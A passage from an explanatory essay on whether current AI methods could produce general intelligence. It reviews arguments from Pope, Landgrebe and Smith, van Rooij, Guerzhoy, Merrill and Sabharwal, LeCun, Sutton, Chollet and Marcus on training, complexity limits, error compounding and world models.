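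Byrnes's objection that search is a poor way to design a learner applies fully here. Developers of language models have so far taken a middle approach, in which they design the learner and training produces abilities such as planning and causal reasoning. Both abilities are on Clune's list of parts that a search could discover.

Anyone running an AI-generating algorithm would be hoping for general AI, so its arrival would be intended, but the kind of AI that resulted might still surprise them. Clune expects the algorithm to produce a complex machine whose workings we would not understand, and he thinks different runs could produce quite different, even alien, kinds of intelligence.

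### Cheap computing as a substitute for understanding

Methods that need little understanding but a lot of computing should become more attractive as computing gets cheaper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that faster hardware makes it easier to build AI by brute force, or by combining techniques that work for reasons nobody understands, but does not obviously make it easier to build safe AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued similarly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that hardware can partly replace skill, so fast computers favour methods that generate candidates and discard the bad ones.

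To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one method needs 10²⁴ operations and a deep theory of intelligence, while another needs 10³⁰ operations and hardly any theory. If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, the first costs a million dollars and the second a trillion, so everybody has to work on the theory. If computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, the second method costs a billion dollars, which several companies could pay even if nobody had found the theory.

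The history of language models fits this view fairly well. Bhatia gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations for GPT-1 in 2018, so GPT-6 Astra took more than fifty million times as many, while the basic pretraining task stayed the same. Developers have also made many clever improvements, but they did not need a theory of intelligence to make them.

For now, though, the expense of large training runs gives some protection against accidental AGI. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The companies that can afford that many are mostly trying to build AGI. They might get it earlier than they expected, but it would hardly be a by-product. That could change once an advertising company can afford a run of the same size to sell more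 products.

### Is training anything like evolution?

All of this reasoning draws partly on evolution, and Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that it shouldn't. Pope, the critic who attributes humanity's sudden leap to culture, bases his argument on how much more often brains update than genomes do. If a brain makes two small updates a second for twenty years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time evolution takes to make one small change to the genome. Without culture, everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. If culture saved even one part in ten thousand of that learning, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than it could through genes.

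AI developers do not waste computing on this scale. They put most of their computing into training one large model. Pope doubts that OpenAI used as much computing to tune GPT-4's design as it did for the final training run, let alone a billion times more. Researchers have tried training with an inner learner and an outer one. In one well-known method, the inner learner used 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one, but later work got about the same results after removing almost all of the inner learner's computing. So Pope sees no untapped reserve that a model could start using halfway through training.

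This is a strong objection to expecting a sudden leap just because humans made one. It is a much weaker objection to the tool-dependence claim, because a model could become general gradually and still surprise a company that wanted a better shopping assistant. Pope's account also implies that a leap could follow if developers set up a search like evolution's, with long-lived learners that start from nothing and lose everything at the end, and those learners found a way to pass on what they knew, though he thinks no sensible developer would set up such a search.

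Pope also argues that the breadth of human abilities came from generations of people widening the range of things there were to learn, not from some small change to the brain's design. He therefore sees no reason to expect a jump in an AI's generality without a matching extension of its training data. If he is right, developers have a warning sign, because they usually know when they are adding new kinds of data. Pope thinks AI could still advance very quickly if it looked for its own training data or did AI research. In the first case, developers would lose much of that warning.

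## The view that limits on machine intelligence can be proved in advance

Most of the disagreements so far are about what training will produce. Some researchers think mathematics already rules out general AI, or at least some ways of making it.

Arguments for provable limits on machine intelligence vary in scope, and the narrower claims have sounder proofs. The mathematician Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that no computer can have general intelligence. If they are right, no method could produce it by accident. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that no method can learn human-like behaviour from examples in a feasible amount of time. Other researchers have proved limits on the transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, when it has to answer at once.

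### Minds that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend the argument of a book they first published in 2022. It has roughly four steps:

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, namely a living body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
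4. A machine with general intelligence would need an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence.

It follows that nobody can build such a machine.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture. A complex system evolves, depends on its context and has no stable set of possible states. It is also non-ergodic, and the formal part of their argument depends on this property.

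A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. Averaged over many players, money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05. But someone who keeps playing will win about half the time, and a win and a loss together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If everyone starts with £100, the average holding after 100 rounds should be about £13,000, while the typical player has 52p.

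This gamble is non-ergodic but easy to model, since one sentence describes it completely. Landgrebe and Smith accept this but say that the example does not apply to real complex systems, which lack recurring patterns. So the argument depends on non-ergodicity and also on the further claim that the world contains too few patterns for a machine to learn what it would need.

Landgrebe and Smith apply the idea to machine learning. Developers use a model's average error on a set of examples to estimate its error on future cases. This is justified only if the future cases come from the same distribution as the examples, and in an open world they often don't. In the spring of 2020, there would have been little reason to trust the forecasts of a model trained on shop sales up to 2019. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a low error in training guarantees nothing about later performance. That is correct,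 but a method without a guarantee may still work. People have no guarantee either, and Landgrebe and Smith think the human brain responds adequately to such situations without preparation.

### Must a general intelligence be a model of a person?

The fourth step is the weakest. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) distinguishes simulating a person's behaviour, which means getting the same results by any method, from emulating it, which means getting them by the same method. General AI only needs simulation. Human intelligence also covers a wide range, and a machine would only have to fall within that range. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that we can't reach the moon because the only way there is by ladder and no ladder is long enough.

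Landgrebe and Smith deny that they are asking for a perfect copy. They say nobody can model even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation on its first attempt, however rough the model. But this still assumes that a machine has to model the parrot to do what the parrot does.

Weather models give a reason to doubt that assumption. A weather model cannot predict whether it will rain on a particular day next month, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow quickly, but it can still generate realistic weather. Similarly, a program does not need to predict what a particular person would say next to hold a sensible conversation.

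Landgrebe and Smith's argument starts from systems like the weather, as the philosopher Jonathan Simon observes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* Simon argues that if coping with an unpredictable world requires an adequate model of it, then people do not cope, because nobody has such a model. If coping requires anything less, a computer might manage it too. Landgrebe and Smith agreed with this reasoning but replied that the argument it defeats was Simon's, not theirs. Simon's reasoning still seems to count against their fourth step.

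Rapaport also finds a gap in the third step. Landgrebe and Smith often write that no "existing" mathematics can model the brain, which describes what people know how to do now. Turing proved a much stronger kind of claim, that no possible program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one exists leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. To rule out better mathematics in future, they cite the doubts of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg.

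Natural selection produced brains without modelling anything, and developers do not need a theory of chess players to train a program that beats them. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a trained network is itself a huge implicit model, and that such models cannot capture complex systems either. Their case would then depend on whether a network can handle situations missing from its training data, which people can test, rather than on whether anyone can copy a brain.

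### Brains as physical systems, and benchmarks as evidence

An obvious objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could simulate it. In its strongest form, this objection uses a principle proposed by the physicist David Deutsch, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they cannot reply that minds involve something non-physical. They give three other answers:

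- The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
- Anyone running the simulation would need the equations for a particular brain and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure.
- Even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict an open environment.

The second answer is a good reason not to expect an atom-by-atom copy of anyone's brain. The third is much less convincing, because a person cannot predict an open environment either. An exact simulation of a person, connected to the world, would therefore be as generally intelligent as the original.

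The other objection is that language models already do well on tests of general ability. Landgrebe and Smith reply that many of the tests are unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the top models scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on the release of a newer version with harder problems and private code.

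These flaws distort scores in opposite directions, since memorized solutions inflate them and tests that reject correct solutions lower them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap between the two versions comes from the harder problems, and that bad benchmarks do not prove general AI impossible. But they expect better tests, with constantly renewed material, to show that machines cannot handle sequences of text absent from their training data. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026, in which AI systems found proofs that nobody had written before.

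### The difficulty of learning to behave like a person

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, that thinking is a form of computation. This implies that some algorithm behaves as people do, and they ask how hard it would be to find one. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can collect flawless examples of human behaviour and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

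Each example pairs a situation, s, with a behaviour, b, and the examples come from a distribution called D. A string of n binary digits describes the situation, so n measures how complicated situations can be. For each situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that people might show, out of a set B of all possible behaviours. Dr Ingenia has to find a program for an algorithm A, within a given limit on length, that satisfies

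Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction is the chance of picking a human-like behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A must beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. For example, if 16 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, chance is 1.56%. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², A needs to be right only about 1.57% of the time. Dr Ingenia's method can also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

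Van Rooij and colleagues state in their Ingenia Theorem that this problem is intractable, which means that the time any method needs grows faster than every fixed power of n. For example, at n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw n-digit binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1. You know in advance that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which is true. With strings of 10,000 digits, "appreciably" could mean an advantage of one part in 10³⁰. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that the problem is NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe that such problems have no fast solution.

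If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, you could run it on the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and then test the program it found on fresh samples. If the program clearly beat chance, you could conclude that a perfect program exists, and if repeated attempts never produced such a program, that none does. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which the usual assumption rules out, so Dr Ingenia cannot have a fast learning method.

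Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks. They write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

### What the proof assumes about the data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that D stands for two different things. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is any distribution that a fast program can sample from, so the labelled strings need not have anything to do with people. A method might learn human behaviour well but be useless on Hirahara's strings, in which case it would not solve Hirahara's problem and there would be no contradiction.

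The proof does show that no fast method can learn every such distribution, and computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s. Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing human behaviour with the labels on the photographs in ImageNet. Every step of the proof stays the same, so the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although neural networks already do. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

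Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Records of people's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, and a learning method can exploit that kind of structure. Guerzhoy compares overlooking this structure to calling one kind of logic puzzle intractable because the broader type is. Deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together is intractable in general, but easy if each condition involves only two statements.

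Someone might try to repair the proof by noting that people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including some whose results no machine could learn to predict. For example, a person could encrypt a message using a secret page of random letters. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If the data leave out the secret page, neither a machine nor another person could predict the encrypted message.

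Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour. Still, the margin over chance in the theorem is tiny, and language models beat chance by far more when they predict what people write. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may succeed in simple situations and expect it to fail as situations become more complex, but their proof gives no reason to think that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which learning fails.

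Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in the journal that had published the theorem, and van Rooij and Guest have gone on to argue that AI systems are only decoys and cannot replace people in psychology experiments. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that the structure of that behaviour does not make it easier to learn. Even then, it would only cover systems that have to behave like people. A general AI could solve the same problems in ways no person would, and reinforcement learning rewards solutions whether or not the method is human.

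### Limits on recognizing general AI

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) shows that whether a system is general depends on which tasks it faces and how often, so "Is this AGI?" has no answer until somebody specifies them. Even a slight change in the mix of tasks can mean that a system no longer counts as general. Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly tell, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI, and that no system can reliably certify itself as one.

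This result means that a laboratory cannot have an infallible test for whether it has built a general AI by accident, though ordinary testing could still leave little doubt. It does not make general AI impossible, just as Turing's result does not prevent programs from finishing.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

The theorems about transformers are mathematically much stronger, partly because a transformer can be defined exactly. It processes text through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text use information from earlier positions. The last layer gives a prediction of the next word or part of a word. The number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the text, so in a single pass a transformer can do many computations in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

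Complexity theorists call the class of problems that this kind of computation can solve TC⁰. The circuits that define it are made of gates, each of which switches on when enough of its inputs are on. One such gate can compute whether most of a million voters chose "yes". Each input length has its own circuit, and the number of gates may grow with the length, up to some fixed power of it, but the depth, meaning the longest path from input to output, cannot grow.

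*Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that circuits of this kind can closely approximate any transformer of fixed depth. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) found that essentially all known results on transformers that answer without written reasoning place them in TC⁰.

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups, and somebody swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. The ball moves to position 3, then to 5, stays there during the third swap and ends at 4. Following the ball through a list of swaps of any length is as hard as any problem in a class called NC¹. Most theorists think NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, which it contains. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth can give the right answer in one pass for lists of every length. With four cups or fewer, shallow circuits are enough.

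The theorem rules out a single network that works for lists of every length, but it does not settle how well a large network can do on the lists it is actually given. A network could work out the combined effect of each neighbouring pair of swaps, then combine those results in pairs, and so on, instead of following the swaps one at a time. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, and twenty for about a million. If each round takes a few layers, a network with a hundred layers is deep enough for any list a person is likely to write.

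### What changes when it can write out its steps

A model that uses a chain of thought makes a new pass for each word it writes, so writing a thousand words gives it a thousand passes in sequence. For the cups, it can write the ball's position after every swap (3, 5, 5, 4), and it needs only the previous position and the next swap to work out each new one.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write. The results assume slightly idealized transformers and some standard conjectures about complexity classes. The middle column below ignores constant factors.

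| Steps allowed for an input of length n | Steps if n is 1,000 | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | 10 | Slightly more at most; still not whether some chain of one-way flights links two airports |
| In proportion to n | 1,000 | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the five cups |
| In proportion to n² | 1 million | The flights problem as well |
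| Up to any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row covers most of what people use computers for, such as sorting lists and solving systems of equations. According to the survey, a transformer with no limit on its number of steps can do anything that any computer can. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) recounts a related result, that a chain of thought lets a transformer with few layers solve step-by-step problems that would otherwise need layers in proportion to the number of steps.

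Merrill and Sabharwal prove the positive results by showing that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads one square of a tape, may change the symbol there, and moves one square left or right. A transformer cannot erase what it has written, so for each step of the machine it writes one step of its own, recording the new symbol and the direction of the move. Adding up the moves gives the machine's current position. To read a square, the transformer looks up the symbol recorded when the machine was last there.

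So the limits on a single pass do not show that a language model that writes out its reasoning is too weak for general intelligence. Such a model may still need too much computation. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. For an input of only a thousand words, n² steps would mean a million passes.

### Having the capacity and learning to use it

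A transformer can express a method if some setting of its weights would carry it out, but training can easily fail to find that setting. The negative results are therefore stronger than the positive ones, because if no such setting exists, no amount of training will produce it. Landgrebe and Smith make the same point about an older theorem. It shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a limited range of inputs, but not that training on finite data will ever find the right network.

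The look-back step in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows how delicate such a setting can be. It represents each position x on the tape as the four numbers x, 1, −x and −1, scaled to length one, and scores two positions by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Equal positions score exactly 1. Positions 2 and 3 score about 0.99, and positions 100 and 101 fall short of 1 by about five billionths. The proof assumes an idealized form of attention that always picks the highest score, but ordinary attention blends items with nearly equal scores, so it would struggle to tell such positions apart. A trained network might find a better way to look things up, but the proof gives no reason to expect that.

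Written steps can also make a method easier to learn. There are ten possible swaps of five cups, and the ball can be in five places, so a model trained on worked examples has only fifty cases to learn. A model trained only on lists of twenty swaps and the final positions faces 10²⁰ possible lists. It may never discover the method, or it may find a rule that works for twenty swaps and fails for thirty. Reinforcement learning falls in between, since nobody shows the model the steps, but it earns a reward if it happens to write useful ones. Even a model that has learned all fifty cases must apply them thousands of times in a row without error, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued that errors build up in such long outputs.

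## The view that today's methods lack parts general intelligence needs

Several well-known AI researchers expect machines to match human intelligence one day, but not with today's methods. They argue, without relying on a theorem, that general intelligence has parts that today's training does not supply, so more data and computing will only make the models better at what they already do.

An argument like this can lead to the conclusion that today's methods cannot produce the missing part, no matter how many resources they are given, or that they produce it inefficiently, for instance by needing a million examples where a person needs three. Only the first conclusion means that today's methods are unsuitable, because even a very inefficient process can produce general intelligence, as evolution did.

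### Errors that add up

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist to found a company called AMI Labs. His best-known argument against language models is a short calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose each token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is correct only if every token avoids the error, so

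P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 0.01), an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 23,000. The chance halves about every 69 tokens. Reducing e to 0.001 makes this decline ten times slower. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can reduce e but denies that it can eliminate the problem. He thinks solving it requires models that do not write token by token.

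Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct. But it assumes that the chance of an error is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that no error can be undone. LeCun's slide, which PPC Land quotes, includes the words "assuming independence of errors". Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

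Whether errors are independent matters because they may cluster. An average error rate of 1% per token could mean that 2% of answers have half their tokens wrong and the other 98% have no errors. Long answers would then be right 98% of the time.

The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. A model solving an equation might write x = 7, substitute it back, find that the two sides differ and start again. Miranda suggests modelling this as a chain with two states, on track and off track, in which each step has some chance r of correcting an error. After many steps, the chance of being on track approaches r / (r + e). The table compares this with permanent errors, taking e as 0.01 throughout.

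| What happens to errors | Chance of being right after 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None can be corrected | 37% | 0.004% |
| The model corrects 90% of them, and the rest are permanent | 90% | 37% |
| The model corrects 99% of them, and the rest are permanent | 99% | 90% |
| Each step has a 20% chance of correcting an existing error | 95% | 95% |

If some errors are permanent, the chance of being right still falls as LeCun describes, but later. It stops falling if every error can eventually be corrected.

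A reliable checker helps even a model that never detects its own mistakes. With e at 0.01, such a model would need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million steps, to get a 1,000-step proof right in one go. If the checker can test each tenth of the proof separately, each part takes 2.7 attempts on average, and the whole proof takes about 2,700 steps. Today's methods include written reasoning and software tools, so the formula doesn't show that they must fail. The formula is more worrying for work that nobody can check along the way. A model writing a long business plan may make a mistake on the second page and base the other thirty on it.

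LeCun has long favoured energy-based models, which give a whole answer a single score. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that this leaves no individual steps at which errors could build up. But turning the scores into probabilities requires adding up a term for every possible answer. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens.

### Predicting what an action will do

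More broadly, LeCun argues that language models have no proper world model. As he explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a world model takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. A system with one can plan in a situation it has never met by predicting where several sequences of actions would lead and picking the one that ends closest to its goal. A robot carrying a full cup could reject a sudden turn because its model predicts a spill, even if it has never spilled anything.

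LeCun says a pure language model needs training for every situation it may encounter. Developers pay experts to write example answers, but these can't cover every question people might ask. A model that seems brilliant may fail on a basic question because nobody trained it on that version.

Yann LeCun does not think more text will fix this. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that language had turned out to be easy for machines and the real world hard, according to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). He added that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

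LeCun spent at least ten years trying to train models to predict video. A language model can assign a probability to each of its about 50,000 tokens, but a model can't do this for every possible next frame of a video, because even a ten-by-ten image whose pixels are each black or white has about 10³⁰ possible versions. Some developers cut the frames into small squares and treat them like words, which LeCun says "doesn't work that well".

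AMI Labs is building world models with a design called JEPA, as Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports. The letters stand for joint-embedding predictive architecture, and training works roughly like this:

1. A network called an encoder turns what the system sees now into a list of numbers, called a representation.
2. An encoder does the same for what the system sees next.
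3. A second network, the predictor, tries to calculate the second list from the first. If the model is for planning, the predictor also receives the action taken in between.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the difference between the predicted list and the real one.

Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. A model that predicts every pixel has to predict how each leaf will move, which nobody could do. A JEPA model can drop the leaves from its representation and keep the ball's position and speed, which it can use to predict where the ball will go. LeCun compares this to the gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules.

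The main difficulty is what researchers call collapse. If the encoder outputs a row of zeros for every scene, the predictor will always be exactly right and the system will learn nothing. Designers therefore have to make the representation keep as much information about the scene as possible while leaving out what cannot be predicted. LeCun proposes eventually stacking such models, with the higher ones ignoring more detail and predicting further ahead.

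Each part of this case has a good reply. Text is full of actions and their consequences, so a network that predicts it well may have to learn something about how the world works. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues write in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that models trained only on text "seem to have an internal model of the world", though they add that not everyone agrees. Such a model also calculates internally with long lists of numbers, and only its output has to be words.

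LeCun's objection about planning applies to "pure" language models. He accepts that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are doing a primitive kind of search, but he no longer counts them as pure. Today's methods already include such systems. His argument against them is about efficiency, because he thinks searching through strings of words is clumsy.

The problem with video frames is also less absolute than it sounds. Diffusion models, which LeCun describes in the same conversation, learn to remove noise from a corrupted picture a little at a time, without needing a list of all possible pictures. Their realistic output shows that a network can learn a lot about pictures without computing the impossible sum, though it does not prove that the network understands the scene.

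At the same event in Seoul, LeCun said that current AI only replays what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software development (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). In those two fields, a computer can often check the answer immediately. This suggests that the obstacle elsewhere may be slow or expensive feedback rather than something missing from the networks.

Fellous and colleagues go further than LeCun by suggesting that general intelligence requires a body, though the body could be simulated. One of their reasons is that all the agents that everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. But those agents are also all made of living cells, so we cannot tell from this pattern which of their shared features are necessary.

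### Learning from what happens

Richard Sutton, who invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning, thinks training language models to imitate people is the wrong place to start. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a system trained this way has no goal, and so no standard for judging one action better than another. In his view, it learns what a person would say in a given situation but not what would happen if it said the same thing.

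Patel objected that a model will predict how a user is likely to respond if you ask it. Sutton agreed that it would answer the question, but said that if the user then did something else, the model would not be surprised, meaning that nothing in it would change.

Sutton thinks more training data would not solve this because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, the idea that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. Nobody can prepare a system for the particular clients, colleagues and habits it will meet in a job, so it has to keep learning there. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, he calls synthetic data (computer-generated training material) "a big mistake". Javed, his former student, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out how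 such a drone should fly before anyone could generate useful training data for it, but they would not be needed if the drone learned from its own flights.

Sutton instead proposes an agent with four parts. A policy chooses actions, a value function estimates how well things are going, a perception system works out the current situation, and a transition model predicts what each action will lead to. The agent improves all four from experience for as long as it runs.

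The value function lets an agent learn from distant goals. Say a chess program puts its chance of winning at 50%, then captures a piece and raises the estimate to 70%. Temporal-difference learning uses that rise to reinforce the capture without waiting for the game to end. Sutton thinks the same principle could guide an agent through founding a company, where the reward might take ten years to arrive.

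He and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents like this. Their first problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new damages what it already knew. They plan to have the network learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. They would also keep adding units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the randomness a network starts with. Javed says developers could not simply apply this to an existing language model and would have to train one from scratch.

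About a week later, Patel argued in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that learning by imitation and learning from rewards can work together. A network with random weights would practically never write a correct proof, so it would never earn a reward to learn from. Imitating people might raise its success rate to one in a hundred, and then it can learn from a proof checker's rewards. The checker supplies both the goal and the standard of correctness that Sutton finds missing. Patel also notes that the Go program AlphaGo became superhuman after starting with human games, although AlphaZero, which used none, was even better.

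Sutton had already told Patel that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas an agent in the physical world has to discover what its actions do. Patel also concedes that training on outcomes is wasteful. A model may write tens of thousands of tokens and learn only whether it passed or failed, while an animal learns from what it sees and hears along the way. A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and if the model passes once in a hundred attempts, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt.

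Sutton also complains that nothing in gradient descent makes a network generalize well. Suppose the right answer is always twice the first of two inputs, but the two inputs are equal in every training example. Weights of 2 and 0 fit these examples perfectly, and so do weights of 1 and 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent changes both weights equally and arrives at 1 and 1. Given the inputs 3 and 1, the network then answers 4 instead of 6. More examples of the same kind would not help, but examples in which the inputs differ would. Generalization therefore depends heavily on the data, which is a serious weakness but not an absolute limit.

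Sutton's case is mostly a forecast about which methods will win. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge didn't have to be bad in principle, but that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". In the 2026 interview, Javed is happy for developers to do as much pretraining as they like, and objects only that the learning then stops. In the same interview, Sutton calls the skilled use of language "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He comes closest to saying that today's methods cannot produce general intelligence when he points out that a released model's weights never change. Byrnes and his commenters disagreed about whether written notes and long prompts could make up for that.

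### Skill and intelligence

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, thinks the field has been wrong to measure intelligence by how well a system performs. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) summarizes his 2019 proposal, in which general intelligence is a matter of how efficiently a system acquires new skills from little experience. If one player becomes good at a card game after ten games and another reaches the same level after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure. Chollet also accounts for how much a system knew before it started.

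More data does not fix this, because it raises skill by adding experience. Patel (2025) makes a related point in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI laboratories were then paying other companies to build training environments that teach AI models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel suggests that if AI models were close to learning as people do, training them in one skill after another would be pointless.

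Chollet's preferred remedy is program search, in which a computer tries combinations of simple operations until it finds one that fits the examples it is given. If an example turns the list 3, 1, 2, 5 into 5, 2, 1, 3, the computer can find a program that reverses the list. That program works on lists of any length, and one or two examples may be enough to find it. But with 20 operations to choose from, there are about ten trillion programs of ten steps, so Chollet would have a neural network guide the search. If the network could narrow the choice to three operations at each step, only 59,049 programs would be left.

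A language model that writes a program, runs it on the examples and revises it when it fails is already doing something similar, so the remedy is not obviously outside today's methods. A system that needed a lot of training can also still learn quickly afterwards. People learn quickly partly because their brains are the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. If a model can pick up an unfamiliar task from three examples in its prompt, it can do the task, even if it was trained on trillions of words. The model would score lower on Chollet's measure because of all that training, but an employer would not count the training against it.

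A system that learns inefficiently cannot learn a task that has too few examples. If it needs a million cases to learn about a disease, it cannot learn about one that only thirty people have. General AI has to handle unfamiliar tasks, so a method that stayed this inefficient on every new task would fail to produce it.

*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeats Chollet's most quoted complaint, that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry into language models. OpenAI could have caused this delay even if language models eventually led to AGI.

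### Rules that apply to anything

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do not handle variables reliably. A variable is a placeholder, like the x in "for any x, the output is x". Someone who understands this rule can apply it to new numbers. In one of Marcus's examples, a simple network learns to copy binary numbers from even examples only, such as 0010 and 1010. A person shown 0111 would copy it correctly, but the network outputs 0110 because the last digit was always 0 in training.

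Gradient descent explains the failure. The slope for a weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input is always 0, the slope is 0 too, and the weight never changes, however many more even numbers the network trains on.

Bakshi recounts that Marcus and Ernest Davis argued more generally in 2019 that statistical pattern recognition cannot by itself recombine familiar parts as robustly as people do. Marcus proposes neurosymbolic systems, which join a neural network to software that works with explicit symbols and rules. AlphaGeometry, for example, solved olympiad problems using a trained model to guide a program that makes strict logical deductions.

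In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose extending this approach to fields such as medicine and law. They would write down a field's concepts and the relations between them, generate training examples from these, and train a small specialist model on the examples. For a question about a new drug, for example, a coordinating model would divide the work between a legal specialist and a biochemical one. The researchers accept that large language models already reason deeply in mathematics and coding, and think this is because both fields have rigorous concepts for the models to learn.

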